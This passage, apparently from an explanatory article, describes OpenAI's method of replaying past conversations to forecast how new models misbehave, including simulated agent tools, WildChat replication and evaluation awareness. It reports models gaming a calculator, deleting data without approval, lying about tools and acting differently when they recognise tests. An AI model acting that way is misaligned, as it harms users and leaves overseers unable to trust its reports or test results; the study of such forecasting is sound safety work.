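OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the method for a later release. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for the other categories. But OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 was still the only release with a blind check. The card also reports no calculator hacking in the replay for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The earlier simulation missed most of the calculator hacking in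 GPT-5.4, so this result is reassuring only if the repairs to the simulation worked.

### Agents and simulated tools

Agent sessions are hard to replay because agents change things outside the conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the developer wants to forecast. The team therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent.

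A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to choose the real one. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 42%.

The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol forecast an increase in actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees. OpenAI reports that in a replay of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for the more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

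### When a model recognises a test

A model's behaviour on hard tests can also differ from its behaviour in real use because it may act differently when it recognises a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or pursues goals it shouldn't.

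Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also used automated monitors to search the original model's private reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for any thoughts about how it was graded or supervised.

| | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
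|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or supervision | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% | 0.8% to 29% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save work in a file called `solution.py`. Real conversations that it mistook for tests tended to involve homework or users trying out the model.

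The first row shows that tests look different from ordinary use, but not that the model notices the difference while it works. The 26.8% comes mostly from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, in which the rate was 44%. In 8 of the 15 tests in that group, the monitor found no mention of testing. Thoughts about grading were much more widespread and, according to the monitors, often affected what the model did in alignment tests. The study did not compare the same model's behaviour with and without this awareness, so it can't show how many failures the tests missed as a result.

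Evaluation awareness matters most for misbehaviour that a model is able to avoid, such as deceiving a user about its work. It would matter less for the electricity supplier's false confirmations, because the assistant lacks the information that "accepted" has a second meaning and would presumably make the same mistake in a test.

### Repeating the forecasts with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI's staff tested whether public conversations could replace them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting their conversations be published. The team took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer models write the final replies.

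In the main study, forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private conversations, with average errors of a factor of 2.44 and 1.75 respectively, but they were still informative. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Tests using WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use.

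WildChat did worst on the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors there were about 37 times larger. That figure must use a different measure from their averages, since these six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, for which they give an average error of 3.6. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

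Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader who sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the model had doubts.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 conversation openings from WildChat to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may detect a general tendency towards safe behaviour. Another possibility they consider is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults and provides little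 information about the rare, serious ones it is meant to find. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order, but both judges could share the same bias.

This replication came from the same company as the original study. Other researchers could use WildChat to make their own forecasts, but they would need the developer's production rates to check them.

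### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own models and checked the results against its own data. It published several unfavourable results and corrected an error that had made its method look better, which makes the study more credible. Still, four releases of closely related models can't show how well the method would work for another developer, or after a large change in what a model can do.

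The comparison also provides little evidence about public benchmarks, because the study tested no public safety benchmarks. Challenging Prompts is a private set of conversations in which OpenAI's models had previously failed. A public benchmark such as AILuminate might have predicted the changes better or worse.

A language model grader measures the real rates, so they can be wrong too. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 replies contain a kind of misbehaviour, and the grader finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. The measured rate would be 20 per 100,000, and half of the grader's flags would be wrong. A forecast that uses the same grader could match this rate exactly and still be twice the true rate. OpenAI says that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision than the others. Some graders also need to read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says that this kind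 of monitoring works less well for GPT-6 Astra than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each replay ends after one reply, so it can't show a user gradually becoming dependent on the model or giving up after bad advice. However, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. The 20 categories also don't include flattery as such, which was the fault in the GPT-4o update, so the method would have had to rely on its audit to find it.

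The ChatGPT data exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and all use through the API, which companies use to build their own products. The study would almost certainly not cover the electricity supplier's assistant.

However, the supplier could use the method on its own chats. The current assistant gives about 150 false confirmations in a month's traffic of about 150,000 chats. If a new assistant would give 270, a replay could show the increase before any customer used the new assistant. But the billing software's "accepted" looks like success, so a grader that reads only the conversation would mark all these replies correct. The grader would also need the billing records, or at least a list of customers with prepayment meters.

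### Rare and severe harms

Replaying ordinary traffic can't measure failures that hardly ever occur in it. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Similarly, a perfect score on a 500-item benchmark can't rule out a failure rate of 0.6%.

Even one case of a model giving useful help with a biological weapon could be too many. Few ordinary users ask for such help, and past conversations may contain no serious attempts to get it. An attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies, so the average failure rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. A new tool may also let users make requests that appear in no past conversation. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately create these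 situations, and OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a supplement to such tests.

Targeted tests can also help estimate how often rare failures occur in ordinary traffic, as they did for the supplier's prepayment requests. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, and only in those about a dangerous subject, which make up 1 in 10,000 conversations. A random replay would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding the failure, but a replay limited to that subject would need only about 3,000.
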